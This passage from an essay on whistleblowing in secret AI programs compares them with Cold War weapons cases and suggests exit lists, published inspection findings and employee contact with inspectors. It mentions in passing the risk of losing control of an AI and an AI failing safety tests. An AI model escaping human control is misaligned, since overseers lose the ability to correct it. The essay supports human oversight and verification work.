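A researcher would be most likely to tell outsiders if they were already abroad, as Pasechnik was in Paris, or could get there. Vanunu's abduction and long imprisonment would discourage anyone who doubted that another country could protect them. Those who spoke out would more often do so because they feared the AI or were angry at being lied to than because they had learned that the rival was innocent, since neither Pasechnik nor Mirzayanov seems to have learned that.

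It would be strong evidence against this prediction if several people in a small program made disclosures in its first year while still living in the country. At least two thirds of the whistleblowers in the sample first reported the problem within a year of discovering it, so early disclosure is possible, at least among people who report at all.

If nobody ever reports a covert program, outsiders can't tell whether the staff kept the secret or there was no program. But researchers could test part of the reasoning now by describing an imaginary program to people who work in AI and asking what they would do. Different participants would read different versions, with stronger or weaker evidence that the rival was cheating and a higher or lower risk of losing control. If the evidence about the rival changed people's answers but the risk of losing control did not, then the danger to themselves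 matters much less than the worked example suggests. People may not do what they say they would, though, and Robert Wilson could not explain even afterward why he had stayed.

### Keeping the decision open

A reader of Rotblat's story has proposed that anyone joining a project that raises ethical doubts should first write down why they are joining and what would make them leave. The list should separate events that would definitely make them quit from warning signs that would make them seriously consider it. If possible, they should show the list to someone they trust.

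A researcher in a secret AI program might write that she will leave if inspectors examine the rival's main sites, find nothing and her managers carry on as before. She might also commit to leaving if the AI fails a specific safety test or if managers start suppressing bad results. She has to be able to observe whether each condition is met, so "if the rival gives up" is a poor condition if she learns about the rival only from her own government.

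Rotblat had something like this in his head, because he had worked out in 1939 that he was building a bomb only to deter Germany. The people at Wilson's meeting also had a condition, which was to show the world the bomb before the United Nations was set up. When that deadline passed, apparently nobody reminded them of it, as a friend who had seen a written list might have.

Someone the government won't allow to resign can't leave, even with a list. Its author can also rewrite it, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it narrowed its promise to pause. The list is much easier to make before joining, because afterward even discussing it with a friend might break the secrecy rules.

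The researcher would also need evidence about the rival beyond what her superiors chose to show her. Alibek relied on his own government for evidence and got outdated site names and, later, a summary that contradicted what he had seen in America. Under the draft agreement, the information from monitoring researchers would go to the executive council in reports that kept as much as possible confidential. A scientist in a covert program might therefore hear about the rival's record only from the officials who were deceiving everyone else. Publishing the inspectors' main conclusions would let her check what those officials told her, without revealing every detail of the sites.

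*Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests letting employees see some of what their employer has told the inspectors and giving them regular chances to meet the inspectors in person. This would work only at sites the government had declared. But a covert program would probably recruit from those sites, and those who stayed might notice who had left or where some of the chips had gone.

Talking with colleagues may matter as much as having documents. Rotblat obeyed orders not to tell his colleagues what he knew about Germany, while scientists in Chicago got around the limits on meetings and produced the Franck Report. In a program with a dozen people and thousands of AI agents, a researcher would have few colleagues to meet with. If she discussed her doubts with the AI instead, her managers could read the conversation.
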